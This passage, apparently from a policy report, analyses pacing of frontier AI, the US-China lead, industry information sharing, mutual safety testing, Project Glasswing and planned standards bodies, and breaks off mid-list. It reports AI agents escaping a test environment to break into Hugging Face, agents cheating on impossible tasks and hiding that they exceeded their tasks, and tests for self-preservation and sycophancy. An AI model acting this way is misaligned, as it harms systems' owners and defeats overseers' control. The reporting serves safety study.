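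An agreement can reduce this danger by raising its limit in steps, but only if it lasts long enough. Keeping the chips busy with customers' requests doesn't solve the problem, because a company can switch them back to training. The objection applies mainly to long pauses and fixed caps. If computing power grows fourfold a year, it increases by only about 5% during a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic is trying.

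### Preparing society instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and on open-ended tasks. They therefore urge institutional reform, and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

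Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Its big advantage over pacing is that it doesn't require every developer's cooperation. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software and kept good backups is better protected against an attack by any model, wherever the model's developer is based and whether or not that developer has signed an agreement to slow down.

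The view also weakens the objection that slowing down would deprive people of AI's benefits. If organisations take years to make use of each new model, people lose less when the next one arrives six months late.

This argument is weakest for AI that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment, before any customer had reorganised its work around them. Slow-moving organisations limit how fast AI changes the economy, but they don't stop an agent from breaking into computers, and may well be its easiest victims. Resilience also takes time to build, as Altman suggested after the break-in, so someone who thinks it is the best defence could still want to slow development while it is built. The practical disagreement is over where governments should direct their limited attention. Someone who expects AI's effects to spread gradually would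 favour strengthening institutions, while someone who expects a swarm of agents to escape by next summer would want to slow the developers first.

### The case for stopping

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Berkowitz reported that Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The campaign group PauseAI mainly asks for an international pause under an enforceable treaty, which China would also have to sign. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the group's reasoning that China should want such a treaty if it guarantees that other countries will also stop.

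A halt makes more sense than pacing if nobody knows how to control AI that is much smarter than people and nobody is likely to find out in a year or two. Slower progress would then only postpone the disaster. Mowshowitz's doubts about current safety standards support this argument, since standards that are inadequate for superintelligence would still be inadequate if it arrived later.

In a November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei does not want to let authoritarian states build powerful AI first or to give up the technology's benefits, and believes that it can be developed safely. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how hard it is technically to make AI safe, and whether a company that sells AI should be the judge of that.

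A treaty would address the fear of authoritarian states if it stopped them, but compliance would be hard to verify. Anthropic noted in its June essay that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a country or company that continues in secret "could inherit the lead". The temptation to cheat exists under pacing too, but it is larger under a halt, because even modest secret progress would put the cheater ahead. People who want a halt therefore need stronger inspections than people who want pacing, and have even less time to set them up.

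### How far can the leaders slow down if others do not?

The hardest objection to any slowdown is that some developers will stay out of it, and a careless developer is still dangerous when its rivals are careful. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". A US law could in principle bind reluctant companies within the United States, but not developers in China.

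Amodei accepts that this limits the plan. Companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead, which Amodei considers a significant national security risk.

A simple calculation shows how tight the limit is. Let L be the lead, measured in months of progress at full speed, and let s be the fraction of full speed at which the leader continues. If the follower keeps going at full speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − s each month, and the follower draws level after

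T = L/(1 − s)

months. With a lead worth eight months of progress, the follower catches a leader moving at half speed in 8/(1 − 0.5), or 16 months. During those 16 months the leader makes eight months' worth of progress, so it has gained eight months for safety work compared with going at full speed.

The leader gains the same amount of time however much it slows down. At three-quarters speed, it has 32 months before the follower draws level, but makes 24 months' worth of progress in that time, so it again gains eight months. If it stops completely, the follower draws level after eight months, and the gain is still eight. The gain is T × (1 − s), where T is the time until the follower draws level and s is the leader's speed as a fraction of full speed, and it always equals the initial lead, L. A leader that insists on staying two months ahead can gain only six months.

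Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is more than an eight-month lead allows unless China slows down too or its progress depends on American progress.

The follower's speed may well depend on the leader's. If a share h of the follower's progress comes from its own work and the rest from copying the leader, then when the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, the follower slows to h + (1 − h) × s. The gap therefore shrinks by only h × (1 − s) a month. A leader that starts L months ahead gains L/h months of extra time before the follower catches up, which is twice its lead if half the follower's progress is copied.

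Restricting the follower's chips works differently, by lowering its speed whatever the leader does. If the follower can manage only a fraction f of full speed, it draws level after L/(f − s) months, and never does if f is no greater than s. For a lead of eight months and a leader at half speed, the results are:

| The follower | Months until it draws level | Months the leader gains |
|---|---|---|
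| Works independently at full speed | 16 | 8 |
| Gets half of its progress by copying | 32 | 16 |
| Gets three quarters of its progress by copying | 64 | 32 |
| Works independently, but has chips for only 80% of full speed | 27 | 13 |
| Works independently, but has chips for only half speed | Never | No limit |

The longer times in the table could easily prove too long. A follower that can no longer copy new advances may put more effort into its own research, which raises h. Smugglers may get around the chip restrictions. If spies steal the leader's newest model, the gap can close in a day.

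### How large is the lead over China?

Epoch AI, which scores models on a combined index of capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, late November 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on copying. But *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported that the difference in performance had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record.

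The last figure, 3%, is hard to compare with the others because it is a difference in test scores. It could represent many months of work if both countries' models are close to the top of a test, or a few weeks where scores are easier to raise.

Even the gaps in months are not quite the right measure for this calculation. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous post, distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, but pacing depends on the forward-looking one. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same steady speed. Suppose that American companies doubled their speed eight months ago, that Chinese companies did not, and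 that the Chinese companies are eight months behind by the backward-looking measure. They would need 16 months to reach today's American frontier at their current speed, or eight if they were about to get the same boost.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, go a step further and ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, among other routes. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The post gives it particular attention because its influence may be large and American companies may be able to do something about it.

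Nobody seems to know how large the benefits of distillation are. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on the blog Interconnects, describes them as very uneven. A developer that lacks its own methods for some skill can improve massively by copying the best model at it, but most distillation is routine processing of existing data. The share h in the calculation therefore probably differs from one capability to another, and a slowdown might hold back Chinese models in some fields and hardly affect them in others.

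*America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if foreign models mostly follow what American companies make public, an agreement among the American companies might achieve nearly as much as a global one, and much sooner. The essay describes this idea as speculative and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from public American capabilities. That measurement would be more useful for deciding how far to slow down than another estimate of the gap in months between American and foreign models.

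The figures for computing power are clearer. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra computing power brings diminishing returns in research, Parrack estimates that the American company's research is about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally good. If the American company halved its speed, it would still do research about 95% as fast as its Chinese rival, and so would lose ground very slowly.

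This is encouraging for pacing, but it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's record. If American companies had been nearly twice as fast since 2023, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind and would now trail by more than a year. Chinese companies may have made up the difference by copying. The American advantage may also be fairly new, since Parrack argues that computing power speeds up research more as AI does more of the work. Parrack also considers the possibility that China could pool its computing power while American companies could not, which would shrink any single American company's advantage.

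### Would losing the lead be a disaster?

Amodei's limit matters only if a Chinese lead would be very dangerous. Amodei wrote in September that such a lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds this danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, there would be little reason to assume that the United States still controlled it.

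Parrack's figures support part of this. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI and China has half a unit. Even with equally good models, the United States could then run 17 times as much AI in its companies and, if necessary, its armed forces.

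The argument is weaker if a small lead can grow quickly on its own, as it might under full recursive self-improvement. A country that got there two months early could be much further ahead a few months later, before a rival with more chips could make use of them. Anyone who thinks this is likely has good reason to guard the lead closely. But people could also lose control of AI most easily in this scenario, which makes it the strongest reason to go slowly. Protecting against both dangers requires China to slow down as well.

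### What China has said, and what it agreed with the United States

China's first response to the September calls for pacing was hostile. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for "open and inclusive development". The commerce ministry described Amodei's essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

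Part of the reason is in the essay itself. Besides asking for a slowdown, Amodei urged Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. The objection has force because chip restrictions, though they give American companies more time by protecting their lead, also give China a reason to suspect in a negotiation that the whole plan is meant to hold it back.

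These replies came from ministries, state media and commentators. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, do not appear to have taken a public position on slowing down. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment" as the American companies. Goldstein had predicted this in June, arguing that China's interest in security safeguards was largely a way to reduce the American advantage.

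Singer thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects current geopolitics more than a permanent stance, and that it may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In one sign of existing concern, the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. But wanting to manage risks is far from wanting to slow down, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to prefer managing risks.

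On 26 September, less than two weeks after Guo's remarks, the two governments announced a more modest agreement at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews, likens the channel to a nuclear hotline. It quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither statement includes any limit on development. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts still thought such steps important because they could keep problems from escalating.

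A hotline would be useful in a case like the summer's break-ins. If an American company's agents accidentally got into a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and an early call could prevent retaliation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly if its own country's models cause a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold for alerts, each government can decide that an embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to report.

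Amodei applauded the hotline in November, and Trump and Xi met again that month at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump promised leaders at the summit that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. By then Beijing sounded more willing than Washington to discuss joint safeguards, although Xi had not offered to slow down either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the next day, listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the things that could strain relations again.

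## What can rival developers do together without slowing down?

A company can warn its competitors about a weakness in their models and still train its own next model at full speed. Such warnings require neither a treaty with China nor a law from Congress, so this cooperation is much easier to start than a slowdown.

### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

The main permanent channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support to work on the safety and security of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to announcements on the Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June (Meserole, 2026). Neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

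In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards;
- threats, such as the methods of people who try to break into or manipulate models;
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the ability to act autonomously.

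Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing for dangerous capabilities and planning how to handle incidents. For example, a company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks can train its own model to resist them.

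By February 2026, members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used this material to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it has published no counts and few examples. A comment in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much each member contributes, or whether members have to contribute at all.

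That gap matters because sharing has a small collective action problem of its own. Suppose each of the six members finds one new jailbreak a month. If they all share, each gives one and receives five. A member that keeps its discovery to itself still receives five, while its rivals stay exposed to an attack it has already blocked. But a member gives up far less by sharing a jailbreak than by delaying a model, and the other five would probably notice if it never shared anything. Cooperation should be easiest when, as here, it requires little sacrifice and the same members deal with each other repeatedly.

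Companies still have reasons not to share information. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists regulatory penalties, legal liability and loss of competitive advantage, and adds that companies share less when they are unsure what the law allows. Competition law is part of that uncertainty. Information about capabilities of concern is probably the most sensitive. A warning that a new model can act autonomously for long periods also reveals to rivals how far its developer has progressed, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge can lead companies to take fewer precautions.

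Companies have the most reason to share information when doing so also protects their business. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect and block Chinese companies they suspected of copying their models by distillation, according to the OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies* (2026). If this works, it could also widen the American lead, and so give American companies more room to slow down later. But this cooperation is weak evidence that the companies would share information that helps only the public.

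The Frontier Model Forum's newest project is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Without one, two companies may judge the same jailbreak differently, or work on fixing a harmless one while a dangerous one stays open. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how assessors score the amount of capability a jailbreak unlocks, the range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A trick that gets a model to describe a well-known old attack would presumably score low, while a short prompt that lets any beginner produce working attack code would score high.

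In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compared the new jailbreak scale to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Anthropic had earlier drafted its own scale with outside partners. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

Agreeing on good practice is also easier than following it. On 3 June 2026, the Forum published a brief on security practices for AI agents. Seven weeks later, OpenAI, a founding member, disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

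### Testing each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, August 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used its internal safety tests, and both temporarily relaxed some external safeguards, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* This let the testers see more of how the models themselves behaved.

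Anthropic looked for bad behaviour in OpenAI's models, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy.

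Both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than ordinary chat models such as GPT-4.1, according to VentureBeat. That result is more believable because two competitors reached it using separate tests. Comparisons between the companies' models deserve more caution, since a developer may have used its own tests while building its models, which would give those models an advantage on the tests.

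The main advantage of having rivals test each other's models is that they have the expertise to find problems and no reason to overlook them. A rival also has a reason to exaggerate problems, but knowing that its own models are being tested at the same time should restrain it. The drawback for the company being tested is that a competitor learns its model's weak points and may publish them.

The exercise covered only models that were already on sale, which limits what it could prevent. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so such an exchange would not have covered it. Testing models before release would be more useful, but it would show a competitor what was coming. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem if they work for an organisation that has no model of its own to sell.

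### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing prepared for one specific capability, finding flaws in software. By spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at this. The same skill helps defenders repair programs and attackers break into them, so it matters who gets the model first. In April, Anthropic gave early access to organisations that build or maintain important software, and kept the model from the general public.

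Glasswing began with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Most of the partners are not frontier developers, so the project is more a head start that one developer gave to defenders than a pact between AI rivals. It still partly resembles the 2008 effort in which competing software makers jointly repaired an internet flaw.

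Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

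Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often depends on volunteers. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws. The figures for those of high or critical severity show how the numbers fell at each stage:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that security experts had checked | 1,752 |
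| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that were in fact high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws whose severity only Claude had judged, because some maintainers asked to receive reports without waiting for a human check. If the rest of the 6,202 are like the ones experts checked, about 3,900 are real and serious.

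Patching became the bottleneck because people still do most of the work after the model finds a flaw. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, reassess how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and users have to install it. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

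The estimate of 3,900 serious flaws averages almost four per project. A small team that fixed them one at a time, taking two weeks for each, would need nearly eight weeks before it could start on the less serious ones. Until a flaw is patched, anyone who steals the list or gets a similar model could exploit it.

Companies can fix vulnerabilities faster when the code is their own. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. So for open-source software, paying more people to write and check patches may now do more good than building a better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic has agreed to support an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process bug reports.

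In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. There is an innocent explanation for withholding details. Software companies conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that users can update first, and the project was only weeks old. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos was an improvement on Anthropic's earlier models, though not necessarily on other companies' models.

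The complaint about transparency is harder to dismiss. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of findings after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the record only twice, in bulk, and the dates it gave for disclosing flaws were misleading. VulnCheck still considered AI tools such as Claude extremely valuable for finding vulnerabilities. The evidence supports the claim that Glasswing found many real flaws, but there is much weaker evidence about how much safer the world's software became.

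### Sharing accidents and safety research

Companies disclose other people's misconduct more readily than their own mistakes. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on people who tried to misuse Claude and how it detected them, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded. A report that a company's own AI agents broke into someone else's computers during a test is more embarrassing, but could be more useful to rivals who run similar tests.

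Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what outsiders still needed to know: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen warning signs before.

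The law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same way. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as injury or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the break-in met that test. Even where the law applies, developers have to report little more than a date and a short summary.

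Such laws send information to governments, but rival developers need it too. The Forum's brief recommends that companies voluntarily share information about near misses and minor incidents that fall below the legal threshold. It also warns against making a report to the Forum trigger a duty to tell a regulator, because companies would then tell the Forum less. This is a sensible way to help companies learn from incidents, but it leaves the public relying on them to decide which incidents are minor.

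Arnold and Llerena add that under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer details attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both later published fuller accounts of their incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, they attributed much of the behaviour to small operational mistakes that left agents with internet access, and to very hard or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat. Other developers can check their own tests for both problems without learning how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models.

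Outsiders can also collect incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree. Because the list is public, developers outside the Forum can use it.

The three leading American developers have begun to work together more directly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three are also planning a standards body.

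Safety research is in some ways easier to share than information about accidents, because a company can be proud of it. But a paper may reveal something unflattering about a product, or give competitors a method they can sell. The online comment about the Forum suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers send sensitive work privately to other laboratories even when they would not let them publish it. Rivals would benefit sooner, but academics and smaller developers would not. The Forum's members can also fund research that none of them owns. The Forum has announced several rounds of grants, some from an AI Safety Fund that began making awards in 2024.

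### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI went much further than the steps above by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success and help it instead. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The project that OpenAI helped could continue at full speed, or faster.

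The promise probably no longer means much. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles that does not mention it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the promise, which was still in the Charter on its website in late June.

The new principles also weigh against helping a single project finish first. Altman compared human-level AI to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's novels and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Helping one project win would do nearly the opposite, unless that project promised to share what it built.

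OpenAI could easily avoid ever having to act on the promise in its Charter, even if it meant to keep it. The leading developers are only a few months apart, so it is rarely obvious which will reach AGI first, and OpenAI would be judging this when winning seemed most valuable. The promise would be more credible if the Charter named an independent judge and defined more precisely when the commitment applies.

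### Why better preparation does not buy time

In May, Anthropic expected other companies to soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the period before such capabilities become widely available a "defender's window", which may be brief. Glasswing helped defenders use this period, and Anthropic extended it slightly by withholding the model. But no rival had agreed to wait, and Anthropic kept developing new models.

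Suppose maintainers can repair 100 serious flaws a month and have six months before attackers get an equally good model. They would repair 600. If companies double that rate by sharing tools and staff, maintainers would repair 1,200. If AI progress also doubles in speed and the window shrinks to three months, the total falls back to 600.

Cooperation on safeguards can even lead to earlier releases. Anthropic said in May that it would release models of this class to the public once it had much stronger protections against misuse. If a rival had given it those protections, it could have released the models sooner. That may be good when the safeguards work, but it means joint safety work can sometimes speed the industry up, contrary to what some people hope.

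Companies can also share only what at least one of them already knows. If six companies exchange everything they know about jailbreaks, each will block more of them. But if none knows how to keep a model reliably safe when it is much more capable than its developers, sharing won't tell them how. It can save researchers from repeating one another's work, but the remaining experiments still take time, during which each company continues training its next model.

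## Can the industry set and enforce its own safety standards?

Companies that share information about a danger still decide separately how to respond. One developer may delay a release because of a warning about a model's hacking ability, while another developer with the same warning goes ahead. A common standard would set in advance which tests a model must pass and what its developer must do if it fails. In 2026 the leading developers offered to do much of the work of writing such a standard and getting companies to follow it.

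### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed that the United States create a federally overseen organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money, so that the organisation could "attract world-class technical talent" and afford the computing power for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, companies would submit their models voluntarily at first, but passing the review could later become a condition for selling them. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under the oversight of a government agency.

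Amodei and Altman published plans of their own within the same five weeks. Amodei wanted a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day. Altman preferred a US-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, but they disagreed about how much of the final say government should have.

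Hassabis's version won unusual praise from competitors, including Altman and Musk. Part of its appeal may have been commercial. The Trump administration had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company that faces improvised decisions like these has reason to want a predictable procedure, whatever it thinks about safety.

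Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

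According to Stan, the Authority's rules would cover how developers test models before release and report accidents, and how outside auditors qualify for certification. This may be a smaller job than the one Hassabis described. An organisation that runs the tests itself needs many engineers and a lot of computing power. One that writes standards and certifies auditors can be small, but then developers would probably choose and pay the auditors who test their models. It is unclear from published accounts which kind of organisation the companies intend.

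It is also unsettled which other companies will join. Musk praised the July proposal, but neither SpaceXAI nor Meta is among the three companies behind the plan. A report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), named two unresolved problems: whether the rest of the industry will accept the body, and how it will divide the work with government regulators. The working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive, but as of early December the companies do not appear to have announced a choice, a list of members or a launch.

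### What FINRA has that the planned body lacks

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the American public to join it. FINRA writes detailed rules, examines its members' records, and can fine, suspend or expel members that break them. In 2021 it fined the brokerage Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency for financial markets, oversees FINRA. It has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, normally after inviting public comments, and can overturn FINRA's punishments.

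| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that sell securities to the public | Voluntary |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None announced |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Size | More than 3,000 firms | Three founding companies, other members undecided |

FINRA's other powers work because membership is compulsory. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public, so paying even a very large fine is better than leaving. An AI company that left a voluntary body could keep selling the same models, so the body can't impose a penalty larger than membership is worth to the company.

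Suppose that following a standard would cost a company $300 million, because it delays a profitable model, and that the body catches half of all violations. A fine has to exceed $600 million to make cheating a bad bet. But if membership is worth only $200 million to the company, mostly through customers' trust, the company will resign before it pays more than that. Its expected loss from cheating is at most half of $200 million, or $100 million, and complying costs three times as much. In general, a company has a financial reason to comply only if

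C ≤ q × M,

where C is the cost of complying, q is the chance that the body catches a violation and M is the value of membership. For a broker, M is close to the value of the whole business.

The companies could raise M without a law. Banks, hospitals, insurers and government departments might refuse to buy AI from an uncertified developer. Members could also pay a deposit that they would forfeit if they broke the rules, though no report so far mentions one. Pressure from customers works best on products, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened earlier in development. The Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model, so a certificate required only at release would have come too late.

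A small membership is another weakness. If three companies share the new Authority's costs equally, each supplies a third of the budget. A company that is punished severely could withdraw, and the Authority's chief executive might then have to dismiss a third of the staff. Losing any one firm would hardly affect FINRA, and its fees are compulsory, so its members can't threaten it in this way.

Even FINRA's powers do not guarantee that it will find wrongdoing. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, owned a member firm and had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered the fraud before it collapsed in 2008. Examining AI companies would be harder, because a financial examiner can check whether a customer's money is in the account, while researchers have no accepted test that shows an advanced AI model to be safe.

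### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the plan for an independent Authority became public, six companies instead made promises to the President by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name comes from an executive order of the same day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

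The accord consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

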